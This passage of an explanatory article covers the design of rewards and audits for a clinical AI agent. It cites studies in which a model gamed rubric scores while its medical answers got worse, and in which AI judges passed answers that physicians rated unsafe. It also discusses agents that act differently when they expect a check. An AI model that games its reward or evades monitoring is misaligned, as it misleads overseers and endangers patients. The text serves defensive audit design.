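*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept a set of physician-written criteria out of training. The model's score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a retrained version, most of the damage occurred within the first 50 training steps.

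Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to summing the item scores, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with easy advice. Grouping related items, so that a model earned points only if it met all of them, raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8. This supports the summing explanation, but the gain recovers less than half of the loss. A batch exception rate has the same weakness as a summed score, because opposite errors cancel out.

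The same study shows how a developer can test a reward before using it. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An operator could add unwarranted exception claims to stored cases, remove warranted ones and see how each change affects the agent's reward.

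AI models made the final assessments in both studies, and neither study measured harm to patients or tested exception rates. Their results still suggest that the audit design depends heavily on who does the auditing. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care in which AI judges graded each answer pass or fail, and passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

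### Keeping the rate out of the reward

In the last design, the developer trains the agent without using its exception rate. The operator then runs the new version on stored cases and compares the number of exceptions it claims with the expected number, while a panel reviews a sample of its decisions. If the results meet criteria set in advance, the operator releases the version and starts a control chart. If the chart later signals and clinicians find that the new version makes worse judgments about patients, the operator returns to the previous one. A change in the rate alone should not force a return, because it may reflect an improvement.

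The rate is better evidence of an agent's judgement if training doesn't reward the agent for staying within the control limits. Suppose 3 in 10 agents judge exceptions badly. If 90% of the sound agents and 20% of the bad ones fall within the limits, an agent within the limits has about a 9% chance of being bad. If training has rewarded every agent for staying within the limits, perhaps 95% of both kinds will do so, and that chance rises to 30%, the same as for any agent picked at random. More agents then have normal rates, but a normal rate is no longer evidence of good judgement.

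Choosing between versions can also weaken the evidence. A version that claims 50% too many exceptions has about a 22% chance of staying below an upper limit of 44 claims in 1,000 cases with agent A's mix. If a developer tests ten such versions on separate samples, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will pass and could be released. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the chosen version with the one it would replace on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors should not know which version produced which answer.

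A sealed set also loses its independence once its results guide revisions, and Abou Mrad and colleagues note that rotating the cases does not by itself prevent this. They suggest limiting in advance how much feedback developers get from repeated tests. For exceptions, the operator could tell the developer only whether a version passed, not which cases it got wrong. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, which *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions as a defence against reward hacking, is no substitute because the agent still trains on all the criteria eventually.

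If the rate does enter the reward, the operator needs other evidence that training never uses. This should include panel verdicts on sealed cases and random audits of live decisions, whether or not the agent claimed an exception. The agent should not see its running count or which cases reviewers will audit, because it could behave differently when it expects a check.

The independent reviewers should differ from whoever supplied the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss than an outside judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one AI judge but only 13.1 according to a judge from another family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

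Withholding audits from training leaves fewer for the reward, but if half of the audits went into the reward, the earlier chart of disagreements between clinicians and an AI judge would take about eight months instead of four to detect a doubling of the odds of disagreement.
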